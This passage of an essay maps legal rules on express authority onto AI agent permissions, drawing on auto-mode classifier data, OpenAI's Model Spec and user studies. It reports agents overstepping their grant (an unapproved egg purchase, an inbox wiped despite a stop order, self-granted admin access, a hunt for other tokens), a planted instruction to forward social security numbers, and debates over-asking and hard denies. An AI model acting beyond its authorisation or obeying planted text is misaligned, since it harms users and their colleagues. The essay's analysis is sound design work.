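Parliament said it wanted to prevent perjury. Courts did not then let parties to a lawsuit testify, so a man could not deny under oath a promise that a bribed witness claimed to have heard. But a witness can lie about any contract, so perjury alone doesn't explain why Parliament chose these six, and the other reasons differ for each. A guarantor usually gets nothing in return, so the deal itself doesn't suggest that he agreed to it, and people say "don't worry, he's good for the money" without meaning that they would pay themselves. Land was the main form of wealth, and later buyers had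 to know who owned it. A promise that takes years to carry out may outlast the witnesses' memories. Goods are excepted when the buyer has paid a deposit, because the payment already shows that there was a deal.

The one-year entry turned out badly. Courts asked whether the parties could possibly finish within a year, however unlikely that was. So in most American states, a promise to employ someone for life needs no writing, because he might die next month, but a thirteen-month contract does. The entry is also a poor guide to how much memories will have faded by trial, because people can go to court years after a job that took a week.

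Courts handled guarantees more sensibly. Suppose a builder stops work because he owes money to his timber supplier, and the homeowner promises the supplier to pay his debt. Many courts enforce that promise even if it isn't in writing, because her main purpose is to get her own house finished. Since she has an obvious reason to make the promise, it is much less likely that she made it carelessly as a favour or that the supplier invented it.

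In 1954 Parliament repealed most of what was left of the Statute of Frauds' list of contracts that needed written evidence, but kept the requirement for guarantees and land. A standard complaint was that the statute helped people escape promises they really had made. A list of actions for which an AI agent needs express consent can go wrong in the same way, since every entry gives the agent a reason to ignore something its principal plainly wants.

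### Powers that general words do not give

The law on powers of attorney is a closer match for an AI agent. A power of attorney is a document in which a person authorises a representative to manage her affairs, often for a time when she may be too ill to do it herself. NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is a model law from the American body that drafts statutes for states to adopt. Its section 201 lists acts that a representative may perform only if the document expressly grants the authority:

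- creating, changing or ending a trust that takes effect during the principal's life
- making a gift
- creating or changing a right of survivorship, under which one joint owner takes everything when the other dies
- changing who will receive an insurance policy, pension or similar benefit
- delegating the representative's own authority to someone else
- giving up the principal's right to a survivor's pension or annuity
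- using powers that the principal holds as a trustee or in a similar role for others

States can also require express words for controlling the content of the principal's electronic communications and for refusing property on her behalf. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), in force since July 2024, includes the requirement for communications and adds one for foreign financial accounts. It also lets a court grant any of the powers that need express words.

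If the document authorises the representative "to do all acts that a principal could do", the model law lets him sell or mortgage the principal's house, close her bank accounts, borrow money in her name and settle her lawsuits, but it doesn't let him give her granddaughter $50.

This seems backwards. The official comment explains that the listed acts put the principal's property and her plans for inheritance at risk, but selling a house is risky too. The difference is probably that she gets money from a sale at a fair price and nothing from a gift. A change of beneficiary may not affect her finances while she is alive, so people have little reason to check it until she dies. The listed acts are also not what people usually have in mind when they sign a general document. Someone who wants her affairs managed may well need the house sold to pay for a nursing home, but she is much less likely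 to want her representative to decide who inherits.

NCCUSL did not want to forbid these acts. It accepts in the comment that a representative may need such powers to carry out the principal's plans, and it hopes the principal will take advice before granting them. The list also makes up for a check that the law removes elsewhere. A bank generally has to accept a notarised power of attorney, and it doesn't have to investigate the representative or what he is doing. If the bank isn't going to check whether the principal wanted an act on the list, the principal has to authorise it expressly in the document. A server that receives a delete command from an AI agent is in much the same position, because it checks the credentials and then deletes without checking whether the user wanted the deletion.

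The evidence for the list is weaker than its precision suggests. Before the drafting, the Joint Editorial Board for Uniform Trust and Estate Acts surveyed lawyers. Of the 371 who replied, from 44 jurisdictions, more than 70% thought a power to make gifts should be express. These lawyers specialised in wills and elder law, so they know a lot about abuse from the cases that go wrong. They know less about families whose usual birthday cheques stopped only because the document lacked a sentence authorising gifts.

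Section 201 also limits acts that benefit the representative. Even with an express power to make gifts, he may not give the principal's property to himself, or to anyone he has a legal duty to support, unless the document allows it. A paid carer with a general gift power could write a cheque to the principal's niece, but not to her own son if she has a legal duty to support him. Spouses, ancestors and descendants are exempt from this limit, so a husband with gift authority can continue the couple's annual presents to the family. Most principals would expect this exemption, although relatives are also well placed to steal. Exempt relatives still owe the principal the ordinary duties of a representative, and a cap on the amount per recipient applies unless the document changes it.

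### What AI developers put on their lists

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a list much like section 201. It prohibits hacking, deception, acquiring resources, creating sub-agents and self-modification unless the agent's instructions explicitly authorise them. Two of these have close counterparts in the power of attorney, since creating a sub-agent is delegation and acquiring resources resembles a gift to oneself. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the principles for agents to September 2025 and mention no change to them in the August 2026 revision.

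Ordinary risky actions are treated less strictly. OpenAI's examples include spending money, sending emails, deleting files and widening access to a system. It wants agents to keep such side effects small and reversible where possible. The agent and the user should agree at the start on which side effects are acceptable. The agent then does not have to ask each time, and OpenAI warns that repeated questions about trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything automatically.

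One of its examples shows how hard it is to decide when to require explicit consent. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and to delete promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI's preferred reply offers to show her the list of newsletters first, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. Showing the list makes sense because the assistant has to guess which newsletters she doesn't read. The offer to archive is harder to defend, because she said "delete" and specified the period, and she may reasonably wonder what more she would have to say.

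Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier takes the place of most permission prompts, has a longer and more technical list. Anthropic sorts more than twenty default rules into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it out, for example by mass-deleting cloud storage
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging or changing the agent's own permissions
- crossing a trust boundary, for example by running code from an outside repository or searching for usable passwords
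- bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by releasing software to customers or altering a job the agent did not start

There are narrow exceptions, such as installing software packages the project already declares. A user can authorise many of the blocked actions, but the classifier interprets this permission conservatively.

The command alone often doesn't show which group an action belongs to. Uploading code with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of software, is routine if the destination is the team's private repository and a leak if it is a public one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now checks which it is, and it also checks for unsaved work before a Git command that could throw it away. Similarly, "make a gift" in Section 201 describes what a transaction does to the principal's property, whatever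 document the representative signs.

Choosing which actions need confirmation is harder for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, because a click can do many different things. In October 2025, Google gave developers sample safety instructions with its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model. Under these instructions, the agent must get the user's confirmation before actions such as making purchases, sending messages and accepting legal terms. The agent fills in the form first and stops before the final click. This timing is sensible because the user can then see the exact price or message she is approving.

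Askell and Carlsmith give the broadest guidance in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from its models. They prefer judgement to fixed rules in most situations, but favour rules where errors would have very serious consequences, where individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Deleting shared data arguably meets all three conditions, while renaming a local file meets none. Askell and Carlsmith also count needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. They don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm "even if asked to do so", so the principal's express words are not enough to permit the worst actions.

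### Actions that words cannot unlock

Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", even if the user asks for them. Anthropic gives the example of sending code or secrets somewhere external. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own hard denies, which their users can't override by asking.

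The user can therefore still publish her code herself, but in this mode she cannot have the agent do it by asking. The law treats some acts in a similar way. In most places a representative cannot make a will for the principal, even if the power of attorney clearly allows it, so she has to sign it herself.

The argument for a hard deny is strongest when a request is easy to fake and nobody can reverse the act. OpenAI describes a user who pastes in an article and asks for a summary to send to her team. The last line of the article tells the assistant to search her email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The line is part of her own message, so an agent that obeyed any clear request from the user would send the numbers. A rule that no message can override stops this, provided the agent cannot switch modes by itself.

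A hard deny, which blocks an action even when the user clearly asks for it, also blocks people with legitimate reasons. For example, an agent may refuse a developer's plain and sensible request to release an open-source project. This is a severe form of literalism, but it is tolerable because she can release the project herself in a few seconds. For someone who cannot use a keyboard, the agent may be the only practical means of acting. A hard deny would then prevent the action altogether, and a strong form of confirmation would be better.

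### Testing the features the lists share

The lists have five features in common. None of them works alone as a test for whether an action needs express words.

An agent should need express words for an action if a serious loss would remain after someone had undone it. Irreversibility is the most obvious test, but almost everything useful an agent does is irreversible in some sense, including sending a two-line email to say that the user is running late. The sale of a house is very hard to undo, and section 201 lets general words cover it. Some dangerous actions are also easy to reverse. Anthropic reports an internal incident in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Removing that role would have taken a minute, but it would not have undone whatever an intruder might have done with it in the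 meantime.

Requiring express words for every action that affects third parties would also be too broad, because accepting a meeting invitation affects third parties. The test should be whether the action takes something from people who have a claim to it. In those cases, though, the principal's express words may not be enough. If the programmer types "delete Tom's branch", she has authorised the agent as far as she can, but Tom hasn't agreed to lose his work. The agent needs to know whether she has authority over the branch, and if she doesn't, a more formal confirmation from her won't help.

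Benefit to the agent seems at first to have no application to software, which has no children to support and no bank account. Its nearest equivalent is power, such as new credentials, wider permissions or more computing resources. Anthropic describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Each token would have helped with the user's task, which is exactly why benefit to the agent is hard to spot. Still, every agent needs some access, and one that asked before installing a package the project already lists would be a nuisance. Express words are worth requiring when the new power goes beyond the task or would outlast it. (The company that built the agent can also benefit. OpenAI prohibits its models from pursuing revenue for it, and a user should certainly hear about it before her agent buys her a more expensive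 subscription from its own maker.)

A target that the agent chose is a warning sign in another of Anthropic's incidents. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. The user already had a particular job in mind, so the agent was guessing what he meant and could be wrong. A user who asks for a cheap hotel near the station also leaves the target to the agent, but she has no particular hotel in mind and would be annoyed if the agent asked her to name one. She wants the agent to choose, so even a poor choice would be authorised.

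Parliament included much of its list because disputes were likely, but of the five reasons for requiring express words, this is the weakest for AI agents. People often argue about edits to their prose, but these disputes matter little because an agent can restore the earlier draft. A complete log also shows who typed what. A likely dispute is therefore a good reason to require express words only if it would be about what the principal meant, and if the answer would matter to someone who has lost something by then.

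Two conditions seem to be the main reasons for the better entries: the action could cause a serious, irreversible loss, and people who make the general request don't usually mean to include it. "Manage my property" often includes selling property but seldom includes giving it away. "Clean up my branches" usually includes deleting some local copies, but it's unclear whether it includes the remote ones. A designer could check the second condition by asking a sample of users what they had meant.

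General permissions are common among users of agents too. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. While auto mode is on, it suspends the broadest rules and keeps the narrow ones. Section 201 takes the same approach for the same reason, since a user who is tired of prompts about Python scripts has probably not decided to let the agent use one to wipe a server.

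### When demanding words does harm

Waiting for an answer can be worse than acting without one, if only slightly, when the action is reversible. Anthropic lets Claude read files and search text without any check, and edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because version control keeps the earlier text. It also matters who would have to reverse the action. OpenAI prefers actions that the assistant can undo by itself to actions that the user would have to undo. An agent that moves 3,000 photos into new folders can undo the move if it kept a record of where they were. Without that record, the user could spend a weekend putting them back.

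An agent should never require a set form of words for a request to stop. If a programmer types "wait no" while the agent is deleting branches, it should stop at once, even if it had told her that the command was "cancel". Stopping by mistake usually wastes some time at worst. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be warier of instructions that unlock behaviour than of instructions that make it more cautious, and the same asymmetry supports requiring set words to start a risky action but not to stop it. Stopping can sometimes do more harm, as when a database migration would leave the data unusable if it stopped halfway, and the agent should warn the user about that before it begins.

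Doctors normally need a patient's consent, but in an emergency they may treat an unconscious patient without it, under a doctrine that lawyers often call implied consent. The doctrine usually applies only when the patient cannot decide, waiting would threaten her life or seriously harm her health, nobody with authority to decide for her is available in time, and the doctor has no reason to think she would refuse. The name is misleading, because an unconscious patient has implied nothing. The law permits the treatment because she would probably want it and cannot say so. The permission doesn't cover patients who can be woken and asked.

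Two Canadian cases show the limits of inferring consent. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a surgeon performing a caesarean section found tumours in the wall of the womb and tied the patient's fallopian tubes to spare her the danger of another pregnancy. He was liable because doing it then was convenient but not urgent, and she could have decided for herself later. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman after a car crash, even though she carried a card saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused transfusions. He may well have saved her life, but the court made him pay her $20,000 because an earlier express refusal rules out inferring that the patient would have agreed.

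Commercial law has a similar doctrine, agency of necessity, which developed from cases about ships' captains who had to sell or borrow against a cargo in a distant port. A representative may go beyond his instructions if he cannot get new ones in time, if the action is necessary to protect the principal's interests, and if he acts reasonably and in good faith. In *Great Northern Railway v. Swaffield* (1874), nobody came to collect a horse from a station, so the railway put it in a stable and recovered the cost from the owner. In *Springer v. Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and a strike delayed a load of tomatoes, and the railway sold them locally because they were going bad. The railway lost the case because it could have asked the owner first and had not tried.

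An AI agent could face a similar choice when a cloud job stuck in a loop is costing its owner $400 an hour and she isn't answering messages. Suspending the job is like stabling the horse, since it stops the loss and lets her decide later what to do with it. Deleting the job and its data is closer to selling the tomatoes.

OpenAI would not let the agent suspend the job if doing so fell outside the scope agreed with the user. It allows no exceptions, even when an action seems to be in the user's best interest. This is stricter than the law is with captains and railways, with good reason. An attacker can fake an emergency with one line in a log file, and a person who wants a model to break its rules can claim that people will die otherwise. An agent that misjudges a crisis may also do so in thousands of places at once. Even so, a rule is bad if it makes an agent let a job waste money all night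 when the owner would have wanted it paused.

The best solution is to ask the user before an emergency. A user who leaves an agent running overnight can authorise it to suspend jobs, take backups and revoke a leaked password, while reserving deletions for herself. These permitted actions only hold things in place until she returns, so a false alarm does little harm. The law of powers of attorney takes a similar approach to principals who can no longer answer. Under the older model law, a representative's authority ended when the principal lost her mental capacity unless the document said otherwise. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws reversed that default in 2006, because most people want the document for that very situation.

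An agent should stop when nobody has approved an action in advance and waiting would do no great harm, as when a report can be finished the next morning. The user's absence doesn't count as approval. When Anthropic's Claude Code runs without an interface for asking the user, it ends the process after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total.

### Six everyday actions

These cases assume that the principal has given no instructions beyond those in the first column.

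| Action | What the agent needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving old promotional emails after "clean up my inbox" | Nothing more | Tidying an inbox normally includes archiving, and the agent can move the messages back. Permanent deletion would need express words. |
| Buying a train ticket after "book me a train to Leeds on Tuesday morning" | Nothing more, at an ordinary fare | She asked for the purchase and left the choice of train to the agent. It should ask if the only seats left cost five times the usual price. |
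| Deleting four remote branches after "clean up my old branches" | Express permission to delete remote branches, with the four names in view | The request may mean local copies only, and a colleague could lose work. If a branch is his, he has to agree too. |
| Emailing a client a 20% discount after "try to keep this client happy" | Express approval of the discount | The client can rely on the offer as soon as it arrives, and the discount gives away the principal's money. The agent can write the draft without asking. |
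| Giving itself administrator access after "pull last month's billing figures" | Express permission for that access | The figures need only read access. The wider power would outlast the task, and an attacker could use it. |
| Suspending a runaway cloud job while the owner is asleep | Advance permission, which she should give before leaving it to run overnight | Waiting costs her money, and she can restart the job in the morning. Deleting its data should wait for her. |

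## Judging whether an earlier instruction covers the action

Most of an agent's actions rely on an earlier instruction from the principal. If she types a one-sentence instruction at 9:00, the agent may have to decide at 10:30 whether it covers the command it is about to run. Human representatives have always had this problem, and American courts have a fairly precise test for it.

### What a representative may reasonably believe

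The test comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that judges often follow although no legislature enacted it. Under section 2.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a representative has actual authority if he reasonably believes, when he acts, that the principal wishes him to take that action. His belief must also fit what she has communicated to him, so a correct guess from her private notes would not be enough. Because the belief must be reasonable when he acts, it is not enough that it was reasonable a few days earlier.

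Under Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) prints in full, the representative's authority covers what the principal designated or implied, and also acts "necessary or incidental" to her objectives. If the representative knows what she means by a word, that meaning governs, however odd it is. If he doesn't know, the law applies the meaning a reasonable person in his position would have understood. So if the programmer always says "my branches" for the copies on her laptop, and her agent has a record of this, it can't rely on the ordinary meaning to justify acting on the copies on the server.

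Incidental acts are easy to recognise in simple cases. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, and an auctioneer may accept bids. In *Castillo v. Case Farms* (1999), a Texas federal court held that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport. Nobody had to state this authority explicitly, because the workers could hardly have taken the jobs without them.

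It is harder to judge whether an instruction covers the terms of a contract. In an Open Casebook example, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller, who bullied Paul at school, adds a clause that sends any claim about the bullying to private arbitration. Adam has authority to sign a contract for the books, but not one with that clause. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes *Dye v. Tamko*, in which homeowners hired roofers who opened packs of shingles with the maker's terms, including an arbitration clause, printed on the wrapping. In that case, by contrast, the court held the homeowners to the clause because accepting the terms was incidental to buying and installing shingles.

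The two results are consistent because the shingle maker's clause came with the goods the homeowners wanted, while the bully's clause had nothing to do with books. Still, the homeowners lost their right to a trial because the roofers opened a wrapper. An AI agent that clicks "I accept" on a shop's website puts its user in a similar position. Google's sample instructions require an agent to stop before it accepts legal terms, which is a stricter rule than this court applied to the roofers.

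A representative's discretion also depends on how much the principal left open. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who gives her assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services that cost $100 and $75. He probably had authority to do that, because she stressed the urgency and set no spending limit. The law holds her to any reasonable use of the discretion she gave him, even if she regrets giving it. In Riedl and Desai (2025), *AI Agents and the Law*, the boss instead sets a $100 limit, and an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

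An AI agent has no savings to pay the $50 and no job to lose, so the principal bears the loss unless she can recover it from someone else. The threat of liability gives a human assistant a reason to check when he is unsure, but it doesn't give software one. Desai and Riedl conclude that agency law is more useful as a list of harms to prevent than as a set of rules to apply directly to software. I expect the difference in liability to narrow an AI agent's implied authority, so the same instruction from the same boss should allow software fewer expensive guesses than an assistant who pays for his mistakes.

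The official comment to section 2.02 describes three kinds of act that should make a representative doubt his authority: crimes and other legal wrongs, acts that bring the principal no economic benefit (such as the gifts that section 201 also singles out), and acts with serious legal consequences separate from the task, such as giving a lender a claim over the principal's property. For other acts, the need to ask follows from the word "reasonably". A representative who has doubts, and could settle them with one phone call, will struggle to show that it was reasonable to guess. He has more latitude if he can't reach the principal. An AI agent with a chat window open to its principal can nearly always ask, at least during working hours.

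### How auto mode reads authorisation

Claude Code's auto mode has a stricter default than the Restatement. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, the classifier treats the user's messages as the source of authority, and anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It has no general allowance for incidental acts and relies instead on lists of permitted steps.

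The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic included the explanations and outputs, the classifier became worse at spotting overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's explanations influenced the result. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested. The classifier needs the user's messages because a command that looks dangerous on its own may be exactly what the user asked for.

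When an agent delegates part of a job to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, and everything in that instruction would look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the agent delegates, while the classifier can still compare the instruction with the user's request. Similarly, section 3.15 of the Restatement allows a representative to appoint a subagent only if he has authority to do so.

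Three short requests from Anthropic's article show how the presumption works, and where it departs from agency law.

If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier should block the deletion of remote branches, which the request doesn't mention. Under agency law, more of the context would count. If the user had just spent ten minutes complaining that nobody could find anything in the server's list of branches, a reasonable assistant would assume she meant the remote ones, but would still have to work out which were old. In the logged incident, the agent itself chose which branches to delete. A reply of "Yes, the remote ones too" would have authorised deleting remote branches without settling which ones. The user could settle that by approving the names or by giving a criterion that needs no interpretation, such as "the ones I merged before June".

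"Cancel my job" is clearer about the action, but the agent chose the target by its name, which is weak evidence of ownership. If the cluster's records showed exactly one running job under the user's account, a human assistant would cancel it without asking, and section 2.02 would support that decision. Auto mode might still block the command, because the classifier doesn't receive the result of the lookup and so can't distinguish a job number the agent found from one it invented. Anthropic accepts such blocks because showing tool outputs to the classifier would also expose it to any hostile instructions they contain. The user can avoid the problem by typing the job number herself.

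Anthropic treats "can we fix this?" as a question, so it authorises nothing. That is a little literal, since people also say "can you pass the salt?" when they want the salt. A human representative who knew that his boss used "can we fix this?" as an order could treat it as one. The rule is less restrictive than it seems, though, because the agent can still edit project files, and a user who meant "fix it" will often get her fix. The rule matters when the repair needs a riskier action, such as a change to a live database. The agent can then answer, "Yes, by restarting the database, which will disconnect everyone for a minute," and the user has what she needs to decide.

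### How often the classifier gets it wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier let through about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. Anthropic had used the same set to tune part of the classifier, which may make the measured rate too low.

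In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In some cases, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change awaiting review), and the agent was about to force-push, which overwrites the existing history of a branch. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. The classifier found what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence" but didn't check whether it covered this action and its possible damage. It therefore made the same error it was meant to catch in the agent, inferring more consent than the user had given. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

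On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the benign ones. It works in two stages. The first is a fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, that gives a yes or no without reasoning. On its own, the filter missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the benign ones. The second stage reasons through whatever the filter flagged, which reduces the false alarms to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%. More than half of those misses were therefore actions that the filter had flagged and the second stage released. The extra reasoning gave the classifier more chances to wrongly treat something the user had said as justification for the action.

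If one action in a thousand were overeager (an invented figure), then out of 100,000 actions the full classifier would stop 83 of the 100 overeager ones and about 400 harmless ones. The filter alone would stop about ten more overeager actions and about 8,100 more harmless ones. Using the filter alone would therefore be worthwhile only if an overeager action does more than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block.

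A needless block wastes little in auto mode, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. If each one costs ten cents in time and computing, using the filter alone is better once the average loss from a harmful action that gets through exceeds about $78. Losing a colleague's unfinished work costs more than that, unlike losing a stray temporary file, so a designer could reasonably block destructive commands on the filter's result alone and keep the second stage for other actions. However, the filter's 8.5% false-alarm rate is an average over all kinds of action, and the rate may be much higher for deletions than for web searches.

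### Eggs, an inbox and a debugging script

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs available for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including taxes and fees, without asking him, although OpenAI had designed it to get the user's approval before placing an order.

Fowler had asked the agent only to search for eggs, so buying a dozen would have exceeded his request even at $4, though he would probably have complained less. Riedl and Desai discuss the purchase as a problem about price. An agent shopping during a bird flu outbreak has to weigh an unusually high price against coming home without a staple food, and the right choice isn't obvious. This fairly describes the difficulty for an agent told to buy eggs. Fowler could have stopped the purchase if the agent had asked him to confirm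 the shop, item and total, or if it had followed a rule that a request to find something never authorises payment.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts a later failure, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting" but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. It carried on when she told it to stop. The researcher was Summer Yue of Meta, and the agent was OpenClaw. By her account, the arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction to wait in the process.

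If that is right, the agent still had the goal of tidying the inbox but no longer had the limit she had put on it. A human representative couldn't use this as a defence, because a limit doesn't lapse when he forgets it. Her order to stop would also have ended his authority as soon as he had notice of it, under section 3.10 of the Restatement. It would have helped if her mail program had held every deletion by the agent until she confirmed it, because that check wouldn't depend on what the agent remembered. Rewording the limit would not have helped, because it was already clear. The agent's success with the test inbox was some evidence that it could sort email, but didn't authorise it to delete anything in the real one.

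In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent debugging a script prepared a command to post it to GitHub Gist, a web service for sharing code. The agent presumably thought of this because sharing code is a normal way to get help with a bug. But the user may have regarded the script as confidential, and permission to debug a script does not cover showing it to others. Auto mode blocks the posting. In a less strict system, the user could authorise it in one sentence that named the script and the destination.

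### Whether past approvals can replace a fresh one

Asking every time interrupts the user, so an agent might treat ten approvals of similar commands as approval of the eleventh. Agency law allows something like this. A representative may reasonably believe that his principal will accept an action if she has repeatedly seen him do it and accepted it. This reasoning depends on her having noticed what she was accepting.

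Users of coding agents often don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, 20.6% approved requests by default, and 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something.

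An agent that learned from these approvals would partly be learning about its user's deadlines. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" shouldn't by themselves count as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future. Their participants volunteered and described their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The true share who have become careless is probably higher than a third, because few people like to admit carelessness or even notice it in themselves.

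Permission can also be genuine but broader than the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another found that agents with full permission sometimes created extra files and rewrote the project's introductory notes. None of these agents broke a technical limit. The users had given broad access so that the agents could work without interruption, and the agents treated that access as permission to change whatever it covered.

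Refusals also have a scope. A third interviewee turned down several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users distinguish between "you may not read my passwords file" and "do not attempt anything that needs my password". The first leaves the agent free to find another way to do the task, as long as it doesn't read the file, while the second rules out any approach that needs the password. An agent that can't tell which one a user meant should ask before it tries a close substitute.

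### Rules that users write in advance

A standing rule seems better than counting clicks, because the user makes it deliberately, before she is tired or in a hurry. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 American adults who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond those tasks.

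One group of 34 approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The remaining 35 people first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 54% in the group with a reviewing model and 60% in the group that decided everything. After adjustment, the gap between writing rules and deciding everything was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between the rules group and the reviewing-model group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan later added some people to the rules group without random assignment, but the pattern was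 the same in the original randomized sample.

The rules failed mostly because they settled few decisions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left them to decide later, when a prompt appeared. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. When prompted about an excessive action, the rule writers approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything.

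Some of that difference could arise because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so the prompts went to more permissive people. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because the overall figure includes everything that "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who have written rules assume that whatever still reaches them is fairly safe, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

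"Never" would have worked well for private information, since none of the day's tasks required any. Only 10 of the 35 chose it, and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that "never" would block nothing they needed. In the other three categories a firm rule had a drawback, because each contained both necessary and excessive actions. For example, a person who says "never spend money" also stops the assistant from booking the airport ride she asked for.

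Counting all 133 approvals as failures is open to objection, because each prompt described the action in plain language and the participant agreed to it. All 31 rule writers who were asked whether the assistant could ring the airport to confirm the flight said yes, as did 30 of the 34 people who decided everything. They may have thought the call was a good idea. Yan measured whether an action went beyond the assigned task, but a principal is free to extend that task. On most accounts of consent, approving the call authorises it.

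The objection is weaker for other actions. Before the simulation, participants had said how they would want the assistant to handle particular examples. Rule writers later received 56 prompts for excessive actions that they had marked "never", and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or they may have clicked without thinking, since no money was at stake and a careless click had no consequences. Either way, their earlier statements were a poor guide to their later answers, which is a problem for relying on earlier statements alone.

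Writing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. When Yan included the time spent writing the rules, they saved little or no time over a single day, though people who kept their rules for months would save more. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so a designer can't tell how well users are protected by asking whether they feel protected.

Standing permission works better when it is narrower than Yan's four categories. Section 8.06 of the Restatement is a useful model. It covers a principal who agrees in advance to something that would otherwise breach her representative's duty of loyalty. Her consent counts only if he has told her the important facts, and only for a specific act or a specified type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the work. "You may pay this supplier's monthly invoice, up to $400" would pass that test, but "you may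 spend money" would not. If a user has approved five such invoices, the agent can propose the rule and let her accept it, so that she knows it will also apply next month.

### A checklist for scope

Before relying on an earlier instruction, an agent can check whether the principal settled each of five things, either in her own words or through facts that leave no real choice. If the agent had to guess any of them, it should ask, unless a wrong guess would do little harm.

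- Action: did she name this kind of action, or is it a usual step in one she named? Buying petrol is a usual step in delivering a package. Paying for eggs is not a step in finding out what they cost.
- Target: did she identify the branch, job or account, or give a description that only one thing fits? "My job" is enough if she has one job running, and a similar name is not.
- Amount: how much money, or how many items, could she have had in mind? If she set no limit, the agent can assume an ordinary price or quantity. A user who asks for "a few" old files to go hasn't authorised the deletion of 3,000.
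- Time: has anything changed since she spoke? Under section 3.09, in the American Law Institute text, authority ends once the representative should realise that the principal would no longer agree. If a colleague added new work to an old branch this morning, yesterday's permission to delete it has probably expired.
- People affected: who loses something if the agent is wrong, and can the principal agree on their behalf? As with a colleague's branch, her word alone may not be enough.

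## Showing the action so that people read before approving

When an agent has to ask, the user's answer means little unless she has read the question. Researchers measured habituation to software licences, phone permission requests and browser warnings long before people had to approve AI agents' commands.

### Licences, phones and browsers

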